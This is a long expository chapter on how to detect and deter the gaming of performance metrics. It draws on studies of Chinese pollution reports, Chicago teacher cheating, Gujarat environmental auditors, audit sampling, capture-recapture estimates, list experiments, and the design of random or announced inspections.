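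### Too many results just inside a threshold

Since 2004, emergency departments in England have had a target for the share of patients they admit, transfer or discharge within four hours of arrival. Their records typically show a spike in departures just before the deadline. In a hypothetical department, 60 patients leave between 3 hours 30 minutes and 3 hours 40 minutes after arrival, 55 in the next ten minutes, 140 in the last ten minutes before the deadline, and 15 in the ten minutes after it. Judging by the trend, about 50 patients would normally leave in the last ten minutes before the deadline, which leaves about 90 extra departures to explain.

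A spike just before four hours looks the same whether or not the metric is being gamed. Doctors may have hurried to finish treating those patients, which was the purpose of the target. Staff may instead have moved them to another ward to continue waiting, or a clerk may have entered 3 hours 58 minutes for someone who left at 4 hours 20.

Chinese cities had a similar threshold for air quality. Any day with a pollution index of up to 100 counted as a "blue-sky day". Between 2006 and 2010, the share of such days contributed up to 20 points to an annual assessment of each city's environmental performance. A city earned no points if the share was below 30% and all 20 if it was above 85%. Between those levels the score rose linearly, so each extra blue-sky day added about a tenth of a point. Officials could therefore raise the score by reporting an index of 99 instead of 102, but not by improving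 a day from 90 to 60.

*Effortless Perfection* (Ghanem and Zhang, 2013) examined unpublished daily pollution readings from 2001 to 2010. Officials cannot precisely control the weather or thousands of polluters, so true readings should be about as common just above the cut-off for a blue-sky day as just below it. The paper's test draws a histogram of the readings, smooths it separately on each side of the cut-off, and compares the heights of the two curves there. For coarse particles, the pollutant that most often kept a day from counting as blue-sky, readings just below the cut-off were significantly more common than readings just above it in 61 cities, while 50 others showed no such break. Chance would have produced five or six breaks if every city had reported honestly. Readings for sulphur dioxide and nitrogen dioxide, which seldom decided whether a day counted, gave no similar evidence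 of manipulation.

Running this test on the published index can give misleading results, because the formula that converts readings into index points creates jumps in the data. For sulphur dioxide, one index point just above 100 covers about three times as wide a range of readings as one point just below. Even unmanipulated data would therefore show about three times as many values just above the cut-off as just below it, which could hide manipulation. Ghanem and Zhang avoided this problem by testing the readings instead of the index.

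A city near the cut-off can also close factories or restrict driving for a day, which actually cleans the air. This would produce a cluster of days below the cut-off, but Ghanem and Zhang argue that it would not produce a sharp break, because no city can control its air that precisely. The argument is convincing but indirect, and they describe their evidence as suggestive. The break also does not show how officials produced it. A valid daily average for particles needed only 12 hours of readings, so officials could have discarded the worst hours and blamed the equipment without inventing any numbers.

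The test would miss a city that subtracted the same amount from every reading, because this shifts the whole histogram without creating a break. A stronger test result gives more confidence that there is a break, but it doesn't mean there was more manipulation. Ghanem, Shen and Zhang (2020), in *A Censored Maximum Likelihood Approach to Quantifying Manipulation in China's Air Pollution Data*, used a different method to measure the amount and estimated that Beijing had manipulated between 4% and 16.8% of its reported blue-sky days each year. For a city that reported 280 such days, that would be 11 to 47 days.

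### Results that wait for the right moment

Thresholds can also affect when people record a result. In the early years of the job-training programme, agencies had up to 90 days after training ended to report whether a trainee had a job. They could report employed trainees at once and delay reporting the others in the hope that those trainees would find work. According to Heckman and colleagues, this raised the reported employment rate from 47.0% to 58.3%.

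At the end of the year, an agency's best move depended on how close it was to its target. Suppose the target is 60%, and an agency has reported on 120 trainees and still has 20 unemployed trainees to report.

- If 90 of the 120 had jobs, the agency can report all 20 and still pass with 64%.
- If 78 had jobs, it can report ten before its rate drops to 60%, and should keep the other ten for next year.
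- If 66 had jobs, it will fail anyway, so it should report all 20 now and start the new year without them.

The agencies' records fit this pattern. Towards the end of the year, agencies far above or far below the target reported unemployed trainees sooner than those close to it. A seasonal rush of paperwork could explain why every agency might clear its backlog in June, but not why those close to the target held theirs back. An analyst can therefore learn more from a pattern that depends on distance from the target than from a spike alone.

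### Related figures that move apart

When people relabel records, one category shrinks and another grows. If recorded burglaries fall from 1,000 to 800 in a year while unlawful entries rise from 300 to 480, the total barely changes, from 1,300 to 1,280. This suggests that most of the fall in burglaries came from relabelling. A real drop in break-ins would probably have left unlawful entries level or reduced them too. An analyst could make the same comparison between thefts and "taking property without right" in Washington, or between antipsychotic use and schizophrenia diagnoses in nursing homes.

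Legal changes can have the same effect, for example when legislators create an intermediate offence. Police may also be correcting a past tendency to record too many incidents as burglary, or the public may have become more willing to report minor incidents. Gaming is a more likely explanation if the figures diverge soon after the target begins, and only in districts where commanders are under pressure.

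Analysts should decide which figures to compare before looking at the data. Thirty offence categories make 435 possible pairs. If each pair has a 5% chance of appearing to diverge significantly when nothing has happened, about 22 pairs will appear to diverge.

In Chicago, mathematics and reading scores rose sharply after the school system began to hold schools accountable for them in 1996. According to Heckman and colleagues, schools also placed more pupils in special education. *Rotten Apples* (Jacob and Levitt, 2003) notes that the official results excluded some of these pupils' scores. If two pupils who score 20 leave a class of 20 that averages 50, the class average rises to 53.3 without any pupil learning more. But schools may also have identified more children who needed help, and some of the rise in scores was probably real. An analyst can remove the effect of exclusions by comparing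 the same pupils in both years, whether or not their scores officially count.

### Answers that pupils were unlikely to give

Individual records can be implausible even when the totals look normal. Jacob and Levitt looked for classes in which teachers or other staff had changed pupils' answers, given pupils the answers or taught them the questions in advance. They had Chicago pupils' answers to every test question for third to seventh grade between 1993 and 2000.

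They began with gains that did not last. They ranked each class from 0 to 1 by how much its pupils' scores had risen compared with other classes, and then by how much the same pupils' scores rose the following year. They combined the two ranks as

(rank this year)² + (1 − rank next year)²

A class ranked 0.95 one year and 0.10 the next gets 1.71. If it had made average progress in the second year, as the pupils of a very good teacher might, it would get 1.15. A class that was average in both years gets 0.5.

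They then examined the answers themselves, using four measures:

- The least likely block of identical answers. Fifteen weak pupils who all give the same correct answers to the last five, hardest questions are more suspicious than ten strong pupils who all get the first five right.
- How similar the pupils' answers were across the whole test.
- Whether this similarity was concentrated in a few questions, as it would be if someone had changed only those.
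- Whether pupils missed easy questions and got hard ones right more often than other pupils with the same total score.

Neither unusual answers nor a large, short-lived gain is enough on its own to show cheating. Scores vary by chance, and pupils may give similar answers because their teacher spent a month on fractions. But in honest classes the two signs should be almost unrelated. Jacob and Levitt used classes with moderately unusual answers to predict how many of the classes with the most unusual answers would also have large, short-lived gains by chance. They used the excess over this prediction to estimate that cheating occurred in 1.1% to 2.1% of classes on any one test, depending on the cut-offs, and in about 4% to 5% of classes on at least one of the four tests pupils took each year.

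Their method seldom caught moderate cheating. When they altered real answer sheets to simulate a careless cheat who corrected three answers in a row for a quarter of the class, the method caught only 4% of cases. When the cheat corrected six in a row for half the class, it caught a little over half of cases. When the six corrections were scattered, it caught 34%. The method also flagged a simulated good teacher, who raised scores by six questions for half the class, 2% of the time.

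Suspicious classes were also more common where teachers had more reason to cheat or could do so more easily. They became more common among low-achieving classes after 1996, when poor scores began to have consequences. Teachers who gave the test to their own pupils were about 50% more likely to come under suspicion. Classes that combined two grades, where a cheat would need two sets of answers, were 65% less likely to look suspicious.

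### The retest

In spring 2002 the Chicago school system let Jacob and Levitt check their method. A few weeks after the regular test, more than 100 classes took a second test under conditions that prevented staff from cheating. The table shows average gains since the previous spring, in points on the test's standard scale. The citywide average gain on the regular test was 14.3 in reading and 16.9 in mathematics.

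| Classes | Reading, regular test | Reading, retest | Maths, regular test | Maths, retest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspicious answers and large gains | 28.8 | 12.6 | 30.0 | 19.3 |
| Suspicious answers, no large gains | 16.6 | 7.8 | 17.3 | 6.8 |
| Large gains, ordinary answers | 20.6 | 21.1 | 28.8 | 25.5 |

For randomly chosen classes, the figure for both subjects combined fell from 14.5 to 12.2. The retest itself therefore probably lowered scores only slightly, perhaps because pupils tried less hard.

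Some of the fall in the first row could be regression to the mean, since Jacob and Levitt chose these classes partly for their large gains. But this can't be the main explanation, because in mathematics the suspected classes lost 10.7 points, while classes with equally large gains but ordinary answers lost 3.3. The answer patterns therefore helped to separate false gains from real ones. However, 10.7 is an average, so it does not mean that staff had cheated in every suspected class.

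### Why a flag is not a verdict

If 50 of an organisation's 1,000 teams game their metric, a test that catches 80% of them and wrongly flags 5% of the other 950 will flag 40 gaming teams and about 48 honest ones. A manager who punished every flagged team would therefore punish more honest teams than dishonest ones.

The share of flagged teams that gamed the metric depends heavily on how common gaming is, which managers rarely know. If 200 teams gamed, the same test would flag 160 of them and 40 honest teams. If only ten did, it would flag eight of them and about 50 honest teams.

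A second test helps if its errors have different causes from the first test's. If it were equally accurate, it would confirm 32 of the 40 true flags but only two or three of the 48 false ones. More than nine in ten of the remaining flags would be correct, but requiring both tests to flag a team would miss 18 of the 50 gaming teams. Jacob and Levitt's two signs work in this way. With their strictest cut-offs, just over 1% of results were in the top 5% on both signs. If the signs were unrelated in honest classes, about 0.25% of results would be there by chance, so roughly a fifth of the flagged results may have been innocent. A second test adds much less if the same innocent cause, such as a team's unusual kind of work, can trigger both tests.

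It is easier to show that some teams are gaming than to identify them. If nobody were gaming, the first test would flag about 50 of the 1,000 teams, so 88 flags would be strong evidence that some teams are. The flags also help an organisation choose which teams to check. Checking the 88 flagged teams would find 40 that game, whereas checking 88 at random would find four or five.

### Conduct that has left the log

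Tests for bunching, diverging figures and implausible records depend on what is in the log, so they are weak against conduct that no longer appears there at all. Suppose a team in the message-scanning firm sends 1,000 messages a week, 20 of them abusive, and moves only the abusive ones to a private phone app. The remaining 980 messages are genuine and harmless, and nobody has relabelled a message or kept a number just under a limit. The team's total falls by 2%, but such a count typically varies by about 3% by chance.

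Courty and Marschke's test could still work, but only if the firm had a measure of abuse that didn't depend on the log, such as a regular anonymous survey. If the metric were being gamed, the number of flagged messages would stop tracking the survey results.

At the Phoenix veterans' hospital, the chief of primary care noticed that the reported success rate did not fit the long official waiting list, which was a good reason to distrust the rate. But comparing the two figures could not reveal the veterans who were waiting without being on that list, because they affected neither figure.

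## Independent checks: audits, second data sources and estimates of what the log misses

The enrolment data and helpline printouts that exposed the missing veterans at Phoenix did not count towards the reported waiting times, so nobody had a reason to make them look good. They were close to an independent measure, which is a measure of the same conduct that the monitored party neither produces nor is judged by. An audit is more limited because it checks only a sample of records or events against outside evidence. In the identity M = N × s × r, most audits estimate r, while some other checks estimate N or the product of s and r.

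### Environmental auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required factories with high pollution potential to submit a yearly report from an outside auditor, who visits three times and measures pollutants in the factory's air and water. But the factory chooses and pays the auditor. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that factories paid an average of about $480 for an audit, although proper measurements at a typical textile plant would have cost about $800. Many auditors therefore probably did not take all the measurements they reported.

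The experiment covered all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. For a random half, the researchers assigned an auditor at random and paid the auditor a flat $900 from a central fund. Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of these auditors' readings, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the more accurate half of auditors earned $1,050 per audit and the least accurate quarter earned $700.

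Near the end of the second year, the engineers also checked some plants that still hired their own auditors. The auditors at these plants reported 7% of airborne particle readings as above the legal limit, while the engineers found 59% above it. Almost three quarters of the auditors' readings were just under the limit, at 75% to 100% of it, compared with 19% of the engineers' readings.

The next table covers all eight air and water pollutants and follows from the paper's regression results.

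| | Factory hired the auditor | Researchers assigned the auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Readings above the limit, according to engineers | 44.3% | 38.5% |
| Readings above the limit, according to auditors | 15.5% | 33.1% |
| Auditors' figure as a share of the engineers' | 35% | 86% |

The last row is an estimate of r, the share of violations that reached the record. The reform more than doubled this share. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported higher pollution where the researchers had assigned them, so the reform did not work only by attracting firms that were more honest.

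Most of the 29-percentage-point gap between auditors and engineers under the old system was probably false reporting. Some of it could have come from factories running their pollution controls only on the day of the audit, because auditors made appointments and the engineers did not. But factories in the reformed group also knew when their auditor was coming, and the gap there was only about 5 points.

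Factories also polluted less under the reform. About six months after the last audits, a separate survey of both groups found that average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower in the reformed group. Capping the readings of a few very dirty plants reduces this difference to between 0.11 and 0.14. The share of readings within the limit hardly changed, because the reductions came from the worst polluters. They had the most to fear from honest reports, since the regulator often closed plants or cut off their electricity when pollution was more than ten times the limit, but seldom did so for slight violations.

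r had risen sharply and pollution had fallen, but an official who compared only the auditors' reports would have concluded that the reform had doubled the number of violations.

The experiment can't show which part of the reform mattered most, because the researchers introduced most of it as a package. Reported pollution did jump when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus had a separate effect. Re-checking the auditors' readings could not correct for plants that submitted no report, about 30% of the total each year. Duflo and colleagues saw signs that these included some especially dirty plants under the old system. The final survey avoided this problem by covering plants whether or not they had submitted a report.

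### Satellite readings of Chinese power plants

A second sensor can check a whole region without anyone visiting a factory. Zou used satellite data to estimate pollution on days when American monitors were off. *Quantifying coal power plant responses to tighter SO2 emissions standards in China* (Karplus, Zhang and Almond, 2018) used satellite data to check the sulphur dioxide concentrations that power plants measured in their own chimneys and uploaded every hour.

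In July 2014 the legal limit for existing coal plants dropped from 400 milligrams per cubic metre to 200 in most areas, and to 50 in heavily polluted and populous "key regions". A satellite measures all the sulphur dioxide in an area, whatever its source, so Karplus and colleagues limited the comparison to 35 fairly isolated plants, each accounting for at least half of the coal-power capacity within 35 km. The table converts their results from logarithms to percentages.

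| | New limit | Change in plants' reports | Change in satellite readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other regions | 200 | −28% | −19% |
| Key regions | 50 | −40% | about 0% |

Satellite readings should fall less than chimney readings, because the satellite also picks up sources that the new limits did not affect. In the other regions, both measures fell by about 24% among plants with at least 70% of the capacity around them. This is good evidence that the method works and that those plants really cut their emissions.

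In the key regions, the satellite data showed no sign of the reported fall. If total emissions there stayed level while reported emissions fell by 40%, s × r must also have fallen by 40%. Plants may have falsified readings or left out bad hours, which would lower r. They may also have shifted production to boilers without monitors, which would lower s. The satellite data provide an estimate of the change in N, so they can't be used to distinguish between these explanations.

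The evidence from the key regions is fairly thin. It covers 190 monthly observations, which implies only seven or eight plants, and the size of the reported fall is very uncertain. At first, the plants reported meeting the new limit only about half of the time, so they were not all pretending to comply. But they had a reason to cheat, since the penalties for false data had historically been lower than those for exceeding the limit.

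### The jump when monitoring became automatic

China's city air monitors provide a larger test. Local environmental bureaus used to collect the readings and send them to the central government, which did not validate them. In 2012, cities began switching to a system that transmitted readings in real time. The switch changed how easily officials could alter or omit data, while the instruments for measuring coarse particles stayed the same.

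In *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?*, Greenstone, He and colleagues (2022) compared readings from 654 monitoring stations just before and just after the switch to automated monitoring. Reported levels of coarse particles rose immediately by 35%, and the increase lasted. The percentage is a rise of 35 micrograms per cubic metre divided by the average after automation, according to an earlier version of the paper (Greenstone, He and colleagues, 2020). Satellite readings showed no jump at the same time, so the air had not suddenly become dirtier. The new system also required more hours of data for a valid daily average, but this could not account for the increase.

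When N and s stay the same, a jump in the metric shows how low r was before. To estimate the shortfall over the whole earlier period, the researchers trained a neural network on data from after automation to predict ground readings from satellite data and weather, then applied it to the years before. They estimated that true pollution was 29% higher than the reported average, so the old reports showed about 78% of it. This assumes that satellite data and weather had the same relationship to true ground-level pollution before automation as after.

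Only some cities had been under-reporting. Of the 74 with enough data to test separately, 33 showed a statistically significant rise when their monitors became automatic, compared with about two expected by chance. Poorer cities and those with dirtier air tended to under-report more. A rise would also appear in a city that had subtracted the same amount from every reading, a practice that Ghanem and Zhang's test would miss.

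### When the monitor wants other work from the city

Automating air-quality monitors did not stop people from tampering with the air around them. *Strategic Capture of Monitors* (Fisman, Wang and Ye, 2026) reports that a common trick was to spray water near the sensors, and that officials in Xi'an stuffed cotton or gauze into the samplers. In 2016 China's central government therefore took the stations away from the cities and paid six private firms to run them. But a city could still hire its assigned firm for other work, such as monitoring an industrial zone.

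After the reform, the chance that a city signed a contract with its own monitoring firm in a given quarter rose by about 17 percentage points compared with the other five firms, from a typical level of 12.5%. These figures cover only pairs of cities and firms that signed at least one contract during the study. The increase could be innocent, since a firm that already has technicians in a city can probably do other jobs there more cheaply.

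The changes after a city signed such a contract are harder to explain innocently. Reported pollution fell by 3.3% to 5%, while satellite readings showed no significant change. Officials also took fewer enforcement actions against factories within 15 km of a monitor, compared with factories further away. The increase in contracts came mainly from cities whose party secretary was still young enough for promotion.

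Cities chose when to sign these contracts, so the comparison is weaker than a randomised experiment. But the ground and satellite readings had moved together beforehand and diverged only once a contract was in place. Duflo and colleagues had warned that the engineers in Gujarat might start colluding with the auditors if the scheme ran longer than two years. The Chinese results suggest this is a realistic concern, even when the monitored party does not choose or pay the monitor.

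### Low-stakes tests in American schools

Suppose a school curriculum has 20 topics and the state test usually covers the same ten. A teacher can raise scores by dropping the other ten, even though pupils then know less of the curriculum. Every question on the test still matches the curriculum, which is why Koretz (2005), in *Alignment, High Stakes, and the Inflation of Test Scores*, argues that aligning tests with curriculum standards is not enough to prevent inflated scores.

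Researchers can check gains in state test scores against a test that has no consequences for the school. In the United States they usually use the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), which the federal government gives every two years or so to about 1,750 pupils per state in each grade and subject. If pupils are learning more, scores on both tests should rise. If only the state scores rise, the difference between the gains on the two tests is an estimate of how much the state scores are inflated.

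State test scores do rise faster than NAEP scores. *Two Watches* (reardon, Ho and Min, 2026) compares results from 2009 to 2024 and estimates that state tests overstate the NAEP trend by 0.05 standard deviations every two years. Two earlier studies estimated the gap at 0.08. A gain of 0.05 would move a pupil from the middle of the distribution to about the 52nd percentile, which is small but would add up over a decade if it continued.

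Gaming does not explain the whole gap. The two tests cover somewhat different material, so a state that improves its teaching of topics on its own test will show a larger gain on that test than on NAEP. (Pupils may also try less hard on NAEP, but this would affect the trend only if their effort changed.) The gap also cannot be used to tell which kind of gaming occurred, because either teaching to the test or deliberate cheating by educators could produce it. *Source of Lake Wobegon* criticises researchers who blame teaching to the test and dismiss cheating, and calls their evidence "less than abundant". The later comparisons cover many more states and make it clear that the gap is real, but they do not separate the two behaviours.

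The low-stakes NAEP can also be too noisy to judge a single state's progress. Over two years, more than half of the variation between states' NAEP trends comes from sampling error. State tests give somewhat more reliable trends because nearly all pupils take them. As a result, a state-test trend corrected for average bias and noise can sometimes estimate true progress on NAEP better than the measured NAEP trend does.

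### How many records an audit needs

An organisation with no satellite or second test can still check a random sample of its records. If 5% of them are wrong, the chance that a sample of 60 contains no errors is 0.95 to the power of 60, or about 4.6%. The audit will therefore find at least one error about 95% of the time. More generally, if a share p of the records is wrong, a sample of n will contain at least one error with probability

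1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

This holds whether the log has 10,000 records or a million, but only if the auditor picks the records at random instead of letting a manager choose them.

Auditors need larger samples to find rarer errors. If only 1% of records are wrong, a sample of 60 will miss them more than half the time, and an auditor needs about 300 records for a 95% chance of finding one. An audit of 60 records that finds no errors is still consistent with an error rate of up to about 5%.

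Estimating the error rate takes a larger sample than detecting a problem. If three of the 60 records are wrong, the best estimate is 5%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 14%. Estimating it to within about two percentage points would take around 460 records.

The auditor must also decide which records to sample from. Suppose the message-scanning firm handles 40,000 messages a month, of which 160 are abusive. Its software flags 400 messages. Reviewers confirm 120 of these as abuse and dismiss the other 280. Of the 40 abusive messages missing from the count, reviewers wrongly dismissed 30 and the software never flagged the other 10.

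- Checking the 120 confirmed cases can reveal false alarms but will not find any missed abuse.
- Checking 60 of the 280 dismissed messages should find about six that were abusive.
- Checking 60 of the 39,600 unflagged messages will almost certainly find nothing. The auditor would have to read over 10,000 for a 95% chance of finding even one of the ten.

The most useful sample is therefore the dismissed messages, which are also where someone trying to keep the count low would have the best opportunity to do so. Together, these samples estimate r. Federal investigators did not need to sample nursing homes' reported schizophrenia diagnoses because they could check every one against insurance claims. But the firm's auditor draws messages only from the scanned channels, and so learns nothing about abuse on private phones.

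### Capture–recapture

Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them, putting them back and later making a second catch. If a quarter of the marked fish turn up in the second catch, it probably contains about a quarter of all the fish. Analysts can use the same reasoning to estimate how many events a log has missed.

Take the firm in its second year, when its count had halved to 60. It surveys a random quarter of its staff about abuse they received that month and learns of 50 incidents. By comparing dates and details, an outside researcher finds that 15 of them are also in the log. The survey has therefore found 15 of the 60 logged incidents, or 25%. If it found the same share of all incidents, the total is 50 / 0.25, or

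N = 60 × 50 / 15 = 200

The firm had 200 incidents a month before its count halved, so conduct has not improved. The log contains 15 of the survey's 50 incidents, which puts s × r at 0.3. If respondents say which channel each incident took place on, the researcher can estimate s and r separately. Suppose 25 of the 50 happened on scanned channels, including the 15 in the log. Then s, the share of incidents on scanned channels, is 25 / 50 = 0.5, and r, the share of those that the log contains, is 15 / 25 = 0.6.

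The estimate is rough because the overlap is only 15. Its standard error is about 37, so the true total could plausibly be anywhere from 125 to 275. Matching errors can also distort it. If the researcher failed to recognise five of the 15 matches, the estimate would rise to 300. Matching is especially difficult in an anonymous survey, where respondents may leave out the details that would identify an incident.

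The more serious problem is that people may hide the same events from both sources. Suppose there were another 100 incidents in which a manager used a private phone and frightened the victim into silence. None would appear in the log or the survey. The researcher would still have counts of 60, 50 and 15 and estimate 200 incidents, although the true total was 300.

The estimate is also too low if some events are merely harder for both sources to find. Suppose there are 200 incidents, and 100 of them are easier to find. The log and the survey each independently record half of those 100 and a tenth of the rest. On average, they will each contain 60 incidents, with 26 in both, which gives an estimate of about 138.

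Choosing the survey sample at random prevents the firm from asking only people who already use the complaints system, but it cannot make frightened people answer. A third source, such as records from a confidential counselling service, can show whether two sources overlap more than they should, but it will not reveal events hidden from all three. When fear is the main reason for missing records, it is safer to treat the estimate as a minimum.

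### Asking about hidden conduct

People are more likely to admit something if they believe nobody can trace the answer to them. An anonymous survey that asks what happened, how often and where can in principle estimate N, s and r. Industrial workers told Pransky and colleagues about far more injuries than their employers had recorded. But employees may doubt that a survey is anonymous, especially if it asks for their team and age, and those with a grievance may be more willing to respond.

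A list experiment offers stronger protection because nobody has to answer the sensitive question directly. The researcher randomly divides staff into two groups. One group sees three harmless statements, such as "I worked from home last week", and reports only how many are true. The other group does the same with those three statements plus "I used a private app last week to keep a work message out of the scanner". If the first group averages 1.60 and the second 1.85, about 25% of staff used a private app this way.

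The method does not protect someone for whom all four statements are true, because an answer of four reveals that the sensitive statement is true. Researchers therefore choose harmless statements that are unlikely to all be true of the same person.

Rosenfeld, Imai and Shapiro (2016), in *An Empirical Validation Study of Popular Survey Methodologies for Sensitive Questions*, compared survey estimates of the vote in a 2011 Mississippi referendum on an anti-abortion measure with the official count. Direct questions significantly understated the vote against the measure. A list experiment came much closer, though two other indirect methods were even more accurate.

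One of those methods was randomised response, in which a private coin toss or similar device hides the meaning of each answer. In a simple version, people who toss heads say "yes" whatever the truth, and the rest answer honestly. If 60% say "yes", about 50 percentage points come from people who tossed heads. The other 10 come from the half who answered honestly, so the true rate is about 20%.

This protection makes the estimates less precise. With 500 people in each group and typical variation in their answers, the list experiment might estimate 25% when the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 14% to 36%. Asking 1,000 people directly would narrow the range to between 22% and 28%, if they all told the truth.

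A list experiment also estimates the share of people who do something, not how often they do it. One person in the 25% may have sent a single message and another several hundred, so the experiment cannot supply N by itself. It can show that people are using a channel the log does not cover, which means that s is below 1. Repeating the experiment a year later will detect only large changes, and even a fall from 25% to 15% could easily be chance.

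## Designing monitoring and review that are hard to game

People have often been gaming a metric for years before a survey or an outside audit reveals it. An organisation can make gaming less attractive from the start by choosing carefully when to check, what to measure, how much to reward and who reviews the records, though each choice has drawbacks.

### Announced or random checks

The EPA's published calendar let polluters prepare for the one day in six when monitors were on. Surprise checks make such preparation harder, but Lazear (2006) argued in *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test* that they can be a worse choice than announced checks when checks are rare and penalties are small.

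Suppose a factory gains 1 for each day it breaks a pollution rule, the fine for being caught is 12, and an inspector can visit on one day in six. If the inspector picks the day at random, breaking the rule costs the factory an average of 12 × 1/6 = 2 a day in fines. This is more than it gains, so it obeys every day. If the inspector announces the day, the factory obeys on that day and breaks the rule on the other five.

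With a fine of 3, random visits cost the factory only 0.5 a day on average, which is less than the 1 it gains by breaking the rule, so it breaks the rule every day. An announced visit still makes it comply on the day of the visit, because it would be certain to be fined 3 if it didn't.

The inspector can do better still by announcing two days and secretly choosing one of them to inspect. With a fine of 3, breaking the rule on either day then costs 1.5 on average, so the factory obeys on both.

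| Inspector's scheme | Days obeyed in six, fine of 12 | Days obeyed in six, fine of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Any day, chosen at random | 6 | 0 |
| One announced day | 1 | 1 |
| One of two announced days, chosen at random | 2 | 2 |

Lazear's general model allows for such mixed schemes. The working-paper version, *Speeding, Tax Fraud, and Teaching to the Test* (2004), gives the example of the California Highway Patrol, which announced before a holiday weekend that it would look for drunk drivers along 250 miles of one motorway. According to the Barcelona School of Economics, the economist Jan Eeckhout explains announced speeding crackdowns in Belgium similarly. Drivers slow down where they are sure to meet the police, but not if the same officers are spread thinly over every road.

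These models are about deterrence, and an organisation that also wants to measure conduct may need a different scheme. With a fine of 3, an inspector who announces each visit will always find the factory complying, although it breaks the rule five days in six. If visits are random, the factory breaks the rule every day, and the inspector's findings accurately show this. When penalties are small, an organisation may therefore do better to announce most visits and keep a few secret to find out what happens on other days.

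Random checks that deter no one can also bring in more money. In Lazear's tax example, an authority with few auditors collects more by keeping its audits secret, because everyone then cheats and those who are caught pay fines. An enforcement agency that wants to report large penalties therefore has a reason to prefer checks that don't stop violations.

### When people learn the schedule

The factory in this example knows the odds of a visit. In practice people have to work them out, and frequent visits give them more to learn from. *Slippery Fish* (Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak, 2022) reports a randomised trial of inspections of Chilean vendors who were selling fish illegally, in which mystery shoppers tracked what the vendors did. Inspections worked less well when they followed a predictable schedule and, surprisingly, when they were more frequent.

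An earlier version, *Enforcing Regulation Under Illicit Adaptation* (2018), reports that hiding the fish was about 3.5 times as common under frequent, predictable visits as under any other combination of frequency and predictability. Where visits were predictable, vendors also turned increasingly to freezing, which rose from 7.2% in the first half of the month to 10% in the second. The Chilean results suggest that extra checks can do harm if people learn from them how to get round the inspector, whereas in Lazear's model extra checks never do harm.

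People may also avoid a check altogether. *The Efficient Deployment of Police Resources* (Banerjee, Duflo and colleagues, 2019) studied a campaign against drunk driving in Rajasthan, India. The trial covered 183 police stations, according to J-PAL's *Deterring Drunk Driving in India*. Some stations kept their checkpoint at the best location, and others rotated it among three. Rotation reduced night-time accidents by 17% and night-time deaths by 25%, while fixed checkpoints had no significant effect. Drivers soon learn where a fixed checkpoint is, just as if it had been announced, and drunk drivers can then take another road. Announced checks are therefore most useful where people cannot easily go elsewhere.

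Public transport operators face a similar choice between uniformed and plain-clothes inspectors. *Visible or Covert?* (2026) explains that passengers who expect uniformed inspectors are more likely to buy a ticket, but those without a ticket can spot the uniform and get off. Plain-clothes inspectors may catch more fare evaders but deter fewer.

Random audit dates also need to stay secret. *A Benchmark for Strategic Auditee Gaming Under Continuous Compliance Monitoring* (2026) includes a simulated auditor that draws its dates at random but then discloses them, so a company can prepare just as well as it would for a regular visit. The benchmark also proposes flagging any audited report based on fewer than 500 records, whatever those records contain. This would make it harder to pass an audit by submitting only a few good cases.

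### Secrecy about what is measured

Jeremy Bentham argued in 1830 that candidates for the civil service would study everything if they could not know which parts the examiners would test. Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018), in *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision*, analysed when an employer should use this kind of uncertainty. In their model, a worker has two tasks and knows which is easier, but the employer does not. If the employer announces how much each task will count, the worker tends to neglect one of them. The employer can instead draw up two pay schemes, each favouring a different task, and choose one at random without telling the worker beforehand which applies.

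Suppose the reviewer in the message-scanning firm has ten hours to divide between clearing messages and judging the hard ones carefully. Afterwards, the firm will toss a coin to choose which task to pay for, at £30 for each standard hour's worth of work. She clears messages 10% faster than standard. If she only clears messages, she will earn either £330 or nothing, an average of £165. If she splits her time equally, she will earn either £165 or £150, an average of £157.50. Most people would give up £7.50 on average to avoid an even chance of earning nothing, so she will probably divide her time.

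If she were twice as fast at clearing messages, an equal split would cost her £75 on average, and she might well take the gamble. Ederer and colleagues likewise find that secrecy works best when workers dislike risk and do not strongly prefer one task, and the employer needs both tasks done. Even then, the employer may have to pay more to make up for the uncertainty. But the employer needs to measure only the part that the toss selects, which helps if judging care is expensive.

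Secrecy about how a metric works is easier to defend in some settings than in others. American law schools knew exactly how a magazine ranked them. Some admitted fewer full-time students to raise the typical student's test scores, and some created jobs for their own graduates to improve their employment figures. The magazine signalled that it would become less open about its methods. But a person who loses a bonus or a loan has a much stronger claim to know why, and European data-protection law requires organisations to give people "meaningful information about the logic" of automated decisions about them.

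Secret metrics also leak. Manheim (2018), in *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, points out that people can infer a hidden metric from who receives the rewards, and that managers whose own results depend on it may reveal it. Staff with friends who know the metric then have an unfair advantage.

An organisation can avoid much of this problem by publishing the rules and keeping only the sampling secret. The firm's staff can know what counts as abuse, which channels the rule covers and how to appeal, without knowing which week's messages an auditor will read, just as pupils can know the syllabus without knowing the exam questions.

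### Combined and changing measures

Several measures can be harder to game than one if improving one by gaming it worsens another. Suppose staff in a nursing home with 100 residents switch ten of them from an antipsychotic to an anticonvulsant. The antipsychotic measure improves by ten points. If the regulator adds anticonvulsants to the score at half the weight, the switch still improves the score by five points. If both drugs count equally, the home gains nothing by switching. But a home with many epileptic residents would then score badly unless the regulator excluded them, and excluding them would give homes a reason to record false diagnoses of epilepsy.

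Manheim warns that a complicated score also makes it harder for its designers to foresee how others will game it and for staff to see what they should improve. Adding even a crude measure can still be worthwhile if the alternative is to ignore part of the goal. For example, schools judged only on reading and arithmetic have a reason to drop art lessons, and counting the hours spent on art would at least discourage them from dropping it altogether.

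Rotating the measures gives people less time to learn how to game each one. Exam boards do this when they write new questions every year. But rotation also makes results from different years harder to compare. A firm that surveys staff about bullying one year and reviews messages the next cannot tell whether a better result comes from better conduct or from the change of measure. The firm could keep one measure constant for comparison and attach no reward to it.

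An organisation can also list the possible measures in advance but set their weights later, or discard a measure if the results show that people gamed it, as Manheim suggests. Staff who know this may happen have less reason to put effort into gaming. But whoever sets the weights could use them to favour a friend, and staff have to wait longer to learn how they did. Manheim's remedies include giving the decision to someone with no stake in it and using a lottery whose rules are set beforehand.

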